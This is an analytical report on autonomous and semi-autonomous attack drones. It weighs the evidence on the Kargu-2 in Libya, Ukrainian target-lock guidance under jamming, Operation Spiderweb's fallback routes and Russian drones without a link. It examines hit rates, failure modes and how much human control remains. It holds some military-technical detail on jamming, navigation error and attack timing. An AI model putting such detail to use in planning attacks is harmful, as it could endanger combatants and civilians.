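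Bode and Watts think that STM most likely changed its description of the drone and not the drone itself, and that the Panel's report prompted the change. The timing supports them. But STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's capabilities in its 2018 marketing, so without test results, that material shows only that STM told buyers the drone had an autonomous attack mode.

Whether crews used such a mode in Libya is much less certain. Read literally, the Panel's sentence means that they did, because it describes the weapons as "programmed" to attack without a link. But "programmed" could also refer to how the manufacturer built the software, and the sentence ends by describing a "capability". Bode and Watts read it as evidence of what the drone may be able to do, and conclude that its mode in Libya remains unclear. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer, made the same point to the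 American broadcaster NPR, in a report carried by KPBS (2021).

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University who was among the first to publicise the Panel's paragraph, reduced the dispute to whether even one Kargu-2 operator had chosen to use the autonomous mode against people. In the university's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), he said that nobody knew and that it would be difficult to verify. Even if an operator did, people would still have made some of the decisions. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, points out that programming the drones is itself a form of human control. The degree of control depends on what the crew specified, which the Panel did not describe.

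Turkish officials denied that the reported attack had happened. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, as saying that the Turkish armed forces have an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order and that there was "no possibility" of such an attack. TurDef also noted that the Panel's sources were anonymous. Both points are fair, but the Turkish procedure doesn't establish what the crews did, and some of them may have been Libyan. The United Nations declined to comment, according to a New York Times article preserved as News Sniffer's *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*.

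The evidence that a Kargu-2 killed anyone while operating autonomously is weaker still, and some of it comes from a misreading. In its next paragraph, the Panel discussed the Pantsir S-1, a Russian-made air-defence system that Haftar's side used. It wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft and autonomous weapons together had been highly effective against the Pantsirs, and that "these", meaning the Pantsirs, "suffered significant casualties". The Verge applied the phrase to Haftar's forces in general, though it added that the Panel had not said outright that anyone was killed. The International Committee of the Red Cross reprinted the article in a legal teaching case, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

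Soldiers operate Pantsirs, so attacks on these systems may well have killed people. But the Panel did not separate the losses caused by each type of aircraft, and some may have been caused by the Bayraktar TB-2, the larger Turkish drone that supported the offensive, which fires its missiles on an operator's command. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), an early legal analysis from the Lieber Institute, describes the episode only as a "possible use" of autonomous weapons.

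### Jamming in the same battles

The Panel documented jamming in this campaign, mostly by the side using the Kargu-2. Citing a confidential source, it reported that the Koral, a Turkish electronic warfare system, had neutralised Haftar's armed drones and small surveillance drones. Pantsir crews sometimes switched to cameras and other passive sensors to avoid the government side's jamming, but still suffered losses.

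Haftar's forces had some means of interfering with drones. The Panel identified a commercial anti-drone gun in their possession on 20 March 2020, a week before the government announced its offensive. It also reported that operatives from Wagner, the Russian private military company, had given them expertise in electronic countermeasures. But it did not report that anyone jammed a Kargu-2 or that one lost its link for any other reason.

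The case is poor evidence about what loitering munitions do when jamming cuts their links because, according to the Panel, these weapons did not need a link to attack. If that is right, people decided before launch that the drones would attack without one, and enemy jamming would have changed little. A crew might choose such a setting because it expects jamming, or because its own side's jammers could disrupt its link, but the Panel did not attribute either motive to the crews in Libya.

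### Retellings without the doubts

By the summer of 2021, some writers were leaving out the uncertainty. The Daily Star column *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* attributed to the Panel a statement that the drones were programmed in "autonomous mode", but that phrase does not appear in the Panel's paragraph. A news summary from George Mason University (2021) introduced Kallenborn's work by describing a drone that "autonomously attacked soldiers", although Kallenborn had said it was unknown whether this had happened.

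Academic papers have also repeated the case. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024), written for a leading machine-learning conference, states as fact that some loitering munitions can identify particular people by facial recognition and attack them "without operator involvement". It names the Kargu-2 as one of the foremost weapons with this ability and adds that the drone "was deployed on battlefields in Libya". The paper cites a study by Bode and Watts, who attribute the facial recognition claim to news reports from 2020 and say the drone's mode of operation in Libya is unclear.

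A reader who takes the two sentences together will probably think the drone attacked someone autonomously in Libya, though Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not quite claim that. Later in the same section, they acknowledge that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether forces have used autonomous modes in combat. The Signal went further in 2025, calling the Libyan operation the first known case of "killer robots" being sent out to track, target and kill people.

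These retellings brought no new evidence about the drone's mode, and later UN reporting does not seem to have added any. In its next report, in May 2022, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya added 26 previously unreported arms transfers from earlier periods and named those responsible for two cases it had been unable to attribute in 2021. Its main discussion of the arms embargo did not address how the Kargu-2 had attacked. The Panel's latest report, summarised in Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026), again found Turkey in breach of the embargo, but it covers October 2024 to February 2026, more than four years after the retreat from Tripoli.

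### Why an attack's mode is hard to prove

Investigators can identify a weapon from its wreckage but can rarely tell how it chose its target. In April 2020 a photograph of a dismantled drone in Libya appeared on social media. The Polish company WB Group confirmed that it was one of its Warmate loitering munitions, but Bode and Watts could not determine which side had operated it. Establishing whether a drone was in manual or autonomous mode is even harder, because its airframe, camera and warhead are the same in both. The modes differ in their software settings, and the explosion may destroy the memory that held them.

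Video has similar limits. Footage from the ground of a drone diving at a truck looks the same whether an operator or software chose the truck. Footage from the drone's camera may show a box that software drew around the truck, but not whether an operator then approved the attack. If the drone really had no link, its operator would have received no video of the final approach.

Proving that the link was silent would not prove that software selected the target, because the operator might have locked the drone onto a vehicle before the signal stopped or entered coordinates before launch. To distinguish these cases from a search for targets of opportunity, an investigator would need to know what instructions the crew gave the drone, from the control station's records, a surviving flight log or the crew's testimony. The forces that used the weapon, and sometimes its manufacturer, hold most of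 this evidence and have little reason to release it. The Panel could not get full answers from Turkey even about how the weapons had reached Libya.

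## Ukrainian drones that hold a target after the signal is lost

Ukraine offers much better evidence than Libya of how weapons attack without a link, because pilots, manufacturers and reporters have described individual attacks in detail. Most of these drones are first-person-view quadcopters with a small warhead. They spend little time waiting over a target, so they are closer to one-way attack drones than to loitering munitions. A growing number have target lock, which can finish an attack after the link fails. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of such guidance on short-range quadcopters to 2025. In 2026 it spread to fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front.

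### Why the link fails close to the target

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served with a Ukrainian drone team for six months in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) calls the unreliable radio link the greatest obstacle to using FPV drones. The operator is often up to 10 kilometres away, and hills and buildings start to block the signal as the drone descends.

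Jammers near the target make this worse. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If both transmitters have equal power, a drone 200 metres from the jammer and 10 kilometres from its operator receives the jammer's signal 2,500 times as strongly as the operator's. C.J. Chivers (2025) reports in The New York Times Magazine that these drones have a top speed of about 70 miles per hour. At that speed, they cover the last 200 to 300 metres in 6 to 10 seconds, so a pilot can lose control of the drone with the target in full view.

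Before drones had target lock, a pilot who expected to lose the signal could climb, point the drone at the target and hope momentum would carry it there. Jajcay says this made hitting a doorway or a window much less likely. Even then, a pilot who lost the signal could not call off the attack.

Target lock does not help when jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target to mark. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who complained in 2024 that Russian jammers along the front line were disrupting drones soon after launch. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a "cruise control" for this situation, which CSIS describes as holding the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

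A link can also fail without jamming. The Hornet, an American-made fixed-wing drone, can connect to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal but may lose the signal in a steep dive. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment and a former operator, explained this in August 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Business Insider report.

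### From the mark to the impact

In an attack with target lock, as in any other, the pilot first flies the drone to the area by hand and searches for a target through its camera. In a system that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS, the pilot then flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm tracks the target in the video while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline.

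While the link lasts, the pilot can still intervene. With the VGI-9, the pilot can make small corrections to the point of impact. With the Underdog, a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, the pilot can take back control entirely. Chivers watched a test in which a pilot locked an unarmed drone onto the test team's moving car. The drone dived at the car twice without his help, and both times he took over at the last moment and steered it away. He could not have done so if the link had failed during the dive.

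Chivers also describes a 2025 attack on abandoned warehouses at Borysivka, a village on the Russian border, where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. The third was a Bumblebee, supplied by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The pilot and his navigator compared the camera picture with a map, agreed on a building and released the drone. It lost its link on the way down but carried on and exploded against an outside wall. Another drone filmed the impact, but nobody could tell whether the explosion had harmed any soldiers.

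The video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted shows the sequence on a pilot's screen. According to Euromaidan Press, relying on an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, the signal drops repeatedly early in the footage. At 56 seconds the screen shows that the drone is waiting for someone to confirm a target. Six seconds later the drone locks on, and the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking".

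In this account, all the signal losses come before the lock. The video therefore shows a drone that survived interruptions. It also shows a confirmation step and an attack steered by software, but it is weaker evidence than Borysivka of a drone continuing after it loses its link in the final dive. If Russian forces recorded the picture throughout, the drone was still sending video while it could not receive commands. Euromaidan Press does not report whether the drone hit anything.

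By 2026 such attacks had become routine. Zhluktenko said that a large share of Ukraine's modern drones had target lock and that the operator still made the final choice of target. The makers of the LITAVR, another Ukrainian drone, describe the same division of work between operator and drone. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes an attack on a vehicle about 20 kilometres from the launch point. The link was patchy but the lock held, and other drones confirmed the hit. The Norwegian trade journalist Marius Valle reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch.

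### Hit rates with and without the lock

The most widely circulated figure, a hit rate of about 80% with target lock, started as a forecast. *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a November 2024 Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, attributes it to a Ukrainian official who spoke to Reuters that July. In March 2025, CSIS published a similar figure as an estimate of actual performance. Jajcay kept statistics for his own team, which flew without target lock.

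| Source | Without target lock | With target lock | Basis | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official in The Christian Science Monitor, July 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, as a forecast | No sample given | The government was buying these systems |
| CSIS, March 2025 | About 10–20% overall, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | About 70–80% | Interviews, with no count of flights | Interviewees used or sold the systems |
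| Jajcay, June 2025 | 43% of flights, or 20–30% including missions the team declined | No figure | One team's records over six months, with no total number of flights | He had no product to sell, but advised NATO armies against buying such drones |

CSIS reports that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on its figures. They may have been drawing on experience, or repeating a number officials had already publicised. CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% is between 3.5-fold and eightfold. The gain over the study's highly skilled pilots is only 1.4- to 2.7-fold, so much of the benefit may come from helping mediocre pilots rather than from defeating jammers.

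Jajcay's records allow a rough check. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of his team's flights, Ukrainian jamming about another 3%, and interference from other drones at least 3% more. If target lock had rescued all of those flights, and they had then succeeded as often as the rest, the team's success rate would have risen from 43% to about 68%. Jajcay counted a hit only if the warhead exploded, and in about 10% of flights it did not. If duds count as hits, the same calculation gives about 84%.

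The estimate of 70–80% is therefore plausible, but the calculation is generous because it assumes the pilot always marks the target before the link fails. The rate also depends on which attacks are counted. CSIS does not specify whether its rate is per lock or per launch, and a rate per lock leaves out every drone that never reached a target. Jajcay's own success rate falls by a third to a half when he includes requests his team turned down because of weather, faults or interference.

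Jamming also makes hits hard to confirm. By November 2024 NORDA Dynamics had sold more than 15,000 guidance units. Its chief operating officer, Dmytro Vovchuk, told Reuters that drones using the system had definitely destroyed three tanks, along with many supply targets. He said crews could not always see the result because the most valuable targets have the most jamming around them. A crew that loses its video needs a second drone to find out what happened.

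People who work with the technology disagree about how well it works. ISW quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested it for almost two years and in May 2025 still called it "raw". He said it usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters had trouble getting close enough and following moving targets. Technicians in Ukrainian units told Chivers later that year that weapons with AI guidance tended to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. But in the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex describes hitting what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away and says he could not have done it without the guidance.

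Axe probably overstated the case in July 2026 by writing that AI guidance had largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reported in September that drones trailing a fibre-optic cable made up 70% of those the National Guard used, up from about a fifth. If target lock had made jamming harmless, units would have less reason to accept the drawbacks of a cable.

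### How a locked attack goes wrong

The clearest public example of a drone losing a target it had locked onto is Russian. ISW describes footage, published in January 2024, in which a Lancet-3 loitering munition locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The footage does not show why it veered away. A pilot with a working link might have seen the error, but would have had very little time to correct it.

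Software can also be designed to move the pilot's mark. Mex said his system is trained to recognise cars, motorcycles and other objects. If he marks a car from two or three kilometres away during the approach, the software adjusts the mark to the car. This probably makes a rough mark more accurate. But if two vehicles are close together, the software may select the one the pilot did not intend, and would then partly determine the final target.

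Russian crews have tried to exploit such weaknesses by painting trucks with white stripes or leaf-like swirls. The War Zone's 2026 interview *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* includes pictures of these trucks. The paint may confuse software that has to recognise a truck. It is less likely to defeat software that only follows a patch of the image, since bold stripes could make the patch easier to follow.

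Decoys, such as inflatable tanks, cause a different error, in which the lock works but the drone hits the wrong thing. CSIS reports that decoys fool both operators and recognition software, but also that AI helps identify them. These findings can both be true because software and decoys vary. A simple lock doesn't identify what it is tracking, so the pilot has to spot the fake. The decoy is easiest to see clearly in the last few seconds, when the pilot is most likely to have lost the link.

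A civilian who walks into the target area poses the same problem, with worse consequences. The Underdog could lock on from 400 metres in its early versions and from 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. At 70 miles per hour, it would take about 13 seconds to fly 400 metres and 64 seconds to fly 2,000 metres. Someone on foot could cover about 19 metres in the shorter time and 96 metres in the longer.

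Whether a longer lock range means a longer time without control depends on where the jamming is. If the only jammer is beside the target, the pilot can watch and abort for most of the 64 seconds and loses control only for the last 6 to 10. If jamming covers the whole approach, nobody can stop the attack for a full minute. Neither CSIS nor Chivers reports a case in which a civilian came into view after the link failed, but a crew without video might never learn of one.

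The aim is also fairly imprecise. Operators told CSIS that they expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably hit the tank but not a chosen part of it. Such a miss could matter much more near a house or a queue of cars than in an open field. A simple lock also can't distinguish friend from enemy. During the test Chivers watched, the camera swung past the van where the pilot was sitting, and the software briefly gave him the option of locking onto it.

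### Whether target lock keeps a person in control

According to Hunder, Ukraine's position is that a human must make any decision to strike. Supporters of target lock argue that it respects this rule because a person looks at the target and chooses it, and the software only steers. A pilot who cannot abort during the last ten seconds still has far more recent information than an artillery crew firing at coordinates, and a shell cannot be recalled either. A drone with target lock is also more likely to hit the object the pilot chose than one that coasts towards its target after losing its link.

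This is a good argument about how an individual attack ends, but it doesn't address how many attacks take place. Jajcay found that his team's operations were effectively impossible when enemy jammers were on. Target lock lets commanders order attacks that they would once have called off or lost to jamming, and in those attacks the pilot is especially likely to lose the chance to abort. At Borysivka, the attack that target lock made possible hit a building that two people had just checked against a map. The same ability would be more worrying on a road with civilian traffic.

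A working link gives the operator the chance to abort an attack but does not guarantee that they will. ISW points out that live video should help operators spare civilians, yet Russian operators hit civilians so often that people call the practice a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry concluded that these attacks amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

Critics of target lock worry about what the same equipment could do after a software update. A drone with target lock already has the camera, computer and steering it would need to find and attack a target by itself. The Fourth Law told CSIS that last-stage guidance was the first of five steps towards full autonomy, and that the company was already testing automatic targeting. Nazar Bigun, a co-founder of NORDA Dynamics, told Chivers, "I think we created the monster." Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly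 Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that armies write rules for a weapon when they buy it, but an update a week later may greatly expand what it can do.

The possibility of an update proves little on its own, since almost any armed drone with a camera and a computer could get one. The objection is stronger because some drones already have the extra software. In the War Zone interview, an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov said that the AI on drones such as the Hornet could recognise a type of target and attack it without an operator. He said that his unit's policy reserved the decision "exclusively" for the operator. But he also said that a person "usually" takes the final decision, and that the whole process could run without one "if necessary". Unlike the first rule, the second leaves room for attacks without approval.

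Outsiders can't easily check which rule a crew followed. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Hornet, would not comment on the drone's piloting system. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that AI on its longer-range drones identifies targets in the final phase of flight (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, 2026). Identifying a target can mean highlighting it for an operator or choosing it without one, so the announcement doesn't make clear how much the software decides.

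There is one public claim that Ukrainian forces have already gone further. According to Small Wars Journal, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claimed that around mid-2024, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their own links, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without a human deciding whom to attack. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this. Kokhanovskyy is a named source who knows the industry, and the UN Panel of Experts offered no such source for Libya. But a developer may also gain from a reputation for advanced technology.

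The Azov policy is hardest to follow when jamming cuts the link before the operator has chosen a target. The crew can then follow the policy and probably lose the drone, or let the software find a target. The officer did not explain which his unit does. Crews using simple target lock don't face this choice, because the software can't attack anything until someone marks it. If the drone can also recognise targets, the crew can let it continue, and they may be reluctant to waste it after flying it 200 kilometres.

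Ukraine also has a reason besides jamming to give software a larger role. Its army has fewer soldiers than its enemy, and Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics said in 2026 that autonomous functions let one operator control more drones at once. The Azov officer mentioned the same advantage. Bode and Watts's concern that operators have too many aircraft to watch applies here even where the link works.

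Fibre-optic cable lets armies resist jamming without giving up the ability to abort an attack. The pilot keeps the video feed and control of the drone until impact, unless the cable breaks. According to Jajcay, the cable can snag, the drone cannot easily circle or double back, and 10 kilometres of cable roughly doubled its price when he wrote. At that range, a commander who chooses target lock over cable gives up some human control for a cheaper and more agile drone. Azov's modified drones fly up to 250 kilometres, too far for such a cable, so their crews depend on a radio or satellite link and on whatever the software does when that link fails.

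## How Operation Spiderweb's drones carried on after losing signal

The best-known combat case of drones following a planned route after losing signal is Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched small quadcopters from trucks near the bases, and remote pilots controlled them through Russia's mobile phone networks. Three days later, the SBU said that some drones had lost their signal and continued along a planned route using artificial intelligence.

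### Pilots, phone networks and stored routes

The Security Service of Ukraine's anniversary text, *June 1, 2025*, puts the number of drones at 117 and names four bases: Belaya, Dyagilevo, Olenya and Ivanovo. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) adds a fifth, Ukrainka, where the attack failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

Vasyl Maliuk, the head of the SBU, described the preparations to journalists later that month. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that the pilots gathered at a control point at 5 a.m. on the day of the attack. Each received "a specific plane" as a target, a model of the terrain and a route. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that every drone had its own pilot. UNN's *The most audacious operation of modern warfare*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal account, places the pilots in Kyiv.

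Valeriy Borovyk, whose company First Contact made the drones, said a year after the operation that they were controlled through Russian SIM cards. In *Cobweb architect details how Ukraine's drone strike began as a Moscow mission*, Stezhensky reports that he called the design "a flying cellphone with propellers and a warhead". Borovyk is better placed to know than Yaniv Benbenisti of D-Fend, an Israeli counter-drone company, who suggested in KTVH's *Operation Spider Web* that the trucks relayed the signals. The trucks blew themselves up after the launch, so if Benbenisti is right, any drone still in the air at that moment would have lost its link.

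A phone network also delays the signal. Kawamura's *A Modern Trojan Horse* (2025), a Japanese-language commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, puts the delay at two or three seconds. Weaver's *Walking Into Spiderwebs* (2025) estimates from released footage that the drones flew at about 10 metres per second. At that speed a drone covers 20 to 30 metres during the delay, so a command to turn away sent in the last two or three seconds before impact would have arrived too late, even over a working link.

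To cope with the delay, the drones used ArduPilot, free autopilot software popular with hobbyists. It keeps a drone stable between commands and can fly it through a series of stored waypoints. Weaver explains that at each waypoint the drone can either go on to the next or wait for instructions. He and Janes think the drones flew to the bases this way and the pilots then took manual control.

If so, the drones normally flew the first few kilometres along the planned route, and one that lost its link on the way did not need to change what it was doing. The fallback made a difference only when the drone reached the point where its pilot should have taken over.

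Kawamura, drawing on an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, reports that the truck stood about 6 kilometres from Belaya, the flight took six minutes, and the battery lasted 15 minutes at most. A drone that arrived without a link could therefore have waited up to nine minutes for it to return before having to attack or come down. The limit was probably lower that day because of a strong crosswind.

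### The statement of 4 June 2025

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) wrote that some drones "switched to a pre-planned route using AI after losing signal". The statement comes from *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*, a short text that accompanied a video and is dated 4 June in the SBU's online news index. The SBU also wrote that it had combined autonomous algorithms with "manual operator intervention", and that a drone's warhead went off automatically when the drone touched "a specific target".

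Janes quotes a fuller wording, in which the drones went on "performing a mission" and the target was "specifically designated". The second phrase is clearer about the human role, because a person has to designate the target. It also agrees with Maliuk's account of allocated aircraft and with another text in which the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) called the bombers "designated targets". These accounts give good reason to accept that people had chosen the aircraft before launch, though they all come from the SBU.

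The choice of targets may not have been final. Weaver thinks the pilots directed the drones at whatever targets were available. A pilot who found an empty parking place, or a bomber already on fire, could pick another aircraft, but a drone without a link could only follow the decision made at the morning briefing or earlier.

The statement also supports the claim that some drones could complete the flight alone, but it is much weaker evidence about what the artificial intelligence did. A warhead that fires on contact works the same way whether a pilot, a stored route or recognition software guided the drone to the aircraft. "Using AI" could be an exaggerated description of an ordinary autopilot.

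Outside analysts differ on how much the drones did without their pilots. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) describes drones that continued along their paths while pilots "temporarily lost signal", which leaves open the possibility that the pilots finished the attacks themselves. Kawamura infers that onboard recognition guided the drones in the final stretch, but he notes that the SBU gave no further details about the AI. In CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, published on 2 June, before the SBU's statement, Kateryna Bondar considered it likely that AI helped with aiming but found no public confirmation of autonomous strikes.

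Weaver, writing two days after the statement, found no evidence that the drones were fully autonomous. They flew at about a quarter of their top speed, as he would expect from pilots coping with a delay. They also took off one after another, whereas an autonomous swarm could have launched together and given the defenders less time to react. A designer who did not need pilots would probably have chosen fixed-wing aircraft, which fly much further on the same energy.

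These are good reasons to think that the SBU planned a piloted attack. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a few drones finished without a pilot, because a backup for lost signal would not change the type of aircraft or the order of launch. The footage cannot settle the matter either. It appears to have been sent over the link, so the released videos are mostly, perhaps entirely, of drones whose links worked.

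The SBU had the same difficulty, so its statement about the warhead may describe how the drones were designed to work rather than what anyone saw happen.

The SBU did not say why drones lost their signal, how many did, how many of those regained it, or how many hit an aircraft. Russian jamming could have cut the signal, but so could a gap in phone coverage. Benbenisti pointed out that reception was very good on the highway, away from the base. If it was worse at the base, drones would have tended to lose their signal near the end of the flight, when the pilots needed to take over.

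### From a route to a fuel tank

A drone following a planned route to a set of coordinates needs to know its own position accurately to hit a bomber. Kawamura writes that the SBU did not have to rely on satellite navigation, which Russia often jams, because ArduPilot can estimate position from speed, direction and time. But errors in these estimates build up, and an undetected speed error of half a metre per second would put a drone 180 metres off after the six-minute flight to Belaya. A Tu-95 bomber has a wingspan of about 50 metres, so the drone would probably miss it or hit the bomber parked next to it.

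If the drone had a good position until 30 seconds before impact, the same error would put it only 15 metres out. It would have a fair chance of hitting the bomber, but would hit a particular fuel tank only by luck. A drone that had lost the phone network but still received good satellite signals could do at least as well. Some of the drones could therefore have struck aircraft without recognising anything, but one that had estimated its position for most of the flight would have needed its camera to find the bomber.

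There is some evidence that the SBU had prepared recognition software. CSIS and Chatham House both repeat reports that Ukrainians trained it on old Soviet bombers in a museum, and Kawamura traces the story to a military blogger. First Contact's founder said in January 2024 that the company was working on AI to track and choose targets. In the 2026 interview, he described the SIM cards but did not mention AI, though he said he was careful with secrets.

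The SBU released a photograph that shows red crosses over the fuel tanks of two types of bomber. It is good evidence that people chose the aim points in advance, but a pilot could have used it as easily as a programmer. CSIS notes that the drones in the footage hit the marked places, but this is again evidence mainly about the drones that still had pilots.

If the drones carried the software, how much it decided would depend on its task. People still choose the aircraft when the software only moves the point of impact from the middle of a chosen bomber to its fuel tank. Software that scans a row of bombers and takes the first match selects the individual aircraft itself, which comes close to searching for a target of opportunity. With enough drift, the first task can turn into the second, because the drone may arrive beside the wrong bomber and target that bomber's fuel tank instead.

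### How many aircraft the drones hit

The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, most of them "destroyed beyond repair". Its anniversary text described all 41 as "destroyed". Independent counts are much lower. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025) reports an estimate that US officials gave Reuters. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* collects the work of several groups that study public images, including Dnipro Osint and CyberBoroshno. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025) weighed officials' statements against the image analysis about a month later.

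| Count | Aircraft | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | 41 hit, most destroyed | Its own total, with video of some strikes |
| US officials, in bne IntelliNews | About 20 hit, 10 or 11 destroyed | Not stated |
| Janes | 12 destroyed, 2 damaged, 8 possibly damaged | Satellite images matched with video |
| Dnipro Osint, in The Insider | 15 destroyed or critically damaged | Satellite images |
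| CyberBoroshno, in The Insider | 22 damaged | Video |
| Liang | 12 destroyed | Officials' statements and image analysis |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a hit. Janes lists two bombers at Olenya as only possibly damaged, although video shows drones landing on them. The Insider reports that satellite images showed no significant damage to aircraft at Ivanovo or Dyagilevo, but the SBU's footage shows strikes at both. The warheads may have failed to explode, or the damage may have been too small to see from orbit. Even so, the highest independent counts are only a little over half of the SBU's total.

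The safest estimate is that about a dozen aircraft were destroyed. Liang places all the confirmed losses at Belaya and Olenya, and TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* counts seven wrecked bombers at Belaya alone. Russia's defence ministry, which had reason to play down the attack, admitted that aircraft had caught fire in the regions where those two bases are located.

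None of these counts gives a success rate for the fallback. Several drones may have struck the same bomber, and a burnt-out wreck does not show whether a pilot was still flying the drone that hit it. Borovyk believes that all 117 drones hit their targets. If they did, and they hit no more than the 22 aircraft on Janes' list, each aircraft was hit by more than five drones on average. The SBU has published no list that matches drones to aircraft, so outsiders cannot tell whether the drones that lost their signal did better or worse than the rest.

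### Why a bomber base suits this fallback

A parked bomber is about the easiest target for a drone without a pilot. It is large and has a distinctive outline, and satellite images show where it is. It also stays put, whereas a moving vehicle could be kilometres from its stored coordinates after a six-minute flight.

Bombers sometimes move, so a drone may arrive at an empty stand. On a military airfield, the attacker then usually loses a cheap drone and harms nobody. A drone may also hit an aircraft that no longer matters. At least one of the two A-50 radar planes that drones struck at Ivanovo seems to have had no engines, which software trained on outlines might not account for.

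The law is also simpler there. Parties to a war must always distinguish military objectives from civilian objects, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) applies this rule to autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* (2025) concludes that the bombers were lawful targets because they were military by their nature. A planner could establish this days before the attack, and it would still be true when the drone arrived, whether or not its link had been cut.

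In an example from the same article, soldiers find a civilian van with the keys in the ignition and use it to cross a battlefield, which makes the van a military objective. If they then abandon it and its owner drives it away, it becomes a civilian object again. A pilot watching the video might notice the change, but a drone following a stored route would not detect it, and recognition software would still identify the van as the same one.

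The surroundings matter even when the target is beyond doubt. Burak Oktenli argues in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) that reviewers should be able to say, before a system flies, where human judgement enters in each mode. While a Spiderweb drone was being piloted, a person could judge the surroundings until the last few seconds. In the fallback mode, people had to judge them before launch, which is easier to defend for a target on a fenced runway than for one on a street.

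Even the bases had civilians living nearby. The governor of Ryazan region, where the Dyagilevo base lies, said debris from a downed drone had damaged the roof of a residential building. It is not known whether that drone still had its link.

Spiderweb's own trucks would have been a much harder case for this fallback. They were carrying weapons, so Russia could lawfully have attacked them, but their drivers were civilians who apparently did not know what was in the cargo, and the trucks stopped at places such as fuel stations. A drone sent to a truck's stored position might have found the truck there, as planners expected, but with other customers parked next to it.

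## Russian drones that find targets without an operator

A Spiderweb drone that lost its signal switched to a stored route. By July 2026, Russia was attacking the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with drones that had no radio link, according to Ukrainians who examined the wreckage. Three Russian designs show how this came about. The Lancet needs people to find its target, even if software helps at the end. Early V2Us could use a link but did not need one, and later ones had none. The Molniya began as an ordinary radio-controlled drone, and Russia has since built a version without a control antenna.

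### The Lancet

ZALA Aero, which is linked to the Kalashnikov arms group, makes the Lancet loitering munition. The company says AI has improved the weapon's target recognition and resistance to jamming, but does not name the software or explain how much it decides. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* lists reported upgrades, including better sensors, neural networks retrained on more data, and the ability to hit a weak point on a vehicle. ZALA also says Lancets have attacked fast-moving targets such as Ukraine's Magura V7 sea drones.

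Ukrainian technical specialists told CSIS they doubted that software had controlled the final approach in the sea-drone case, because the manoeuvres in the strike footage looked like those of a human operator. Footage alone is not conclusive, but their assessment is more specific than anything ZALA has published.

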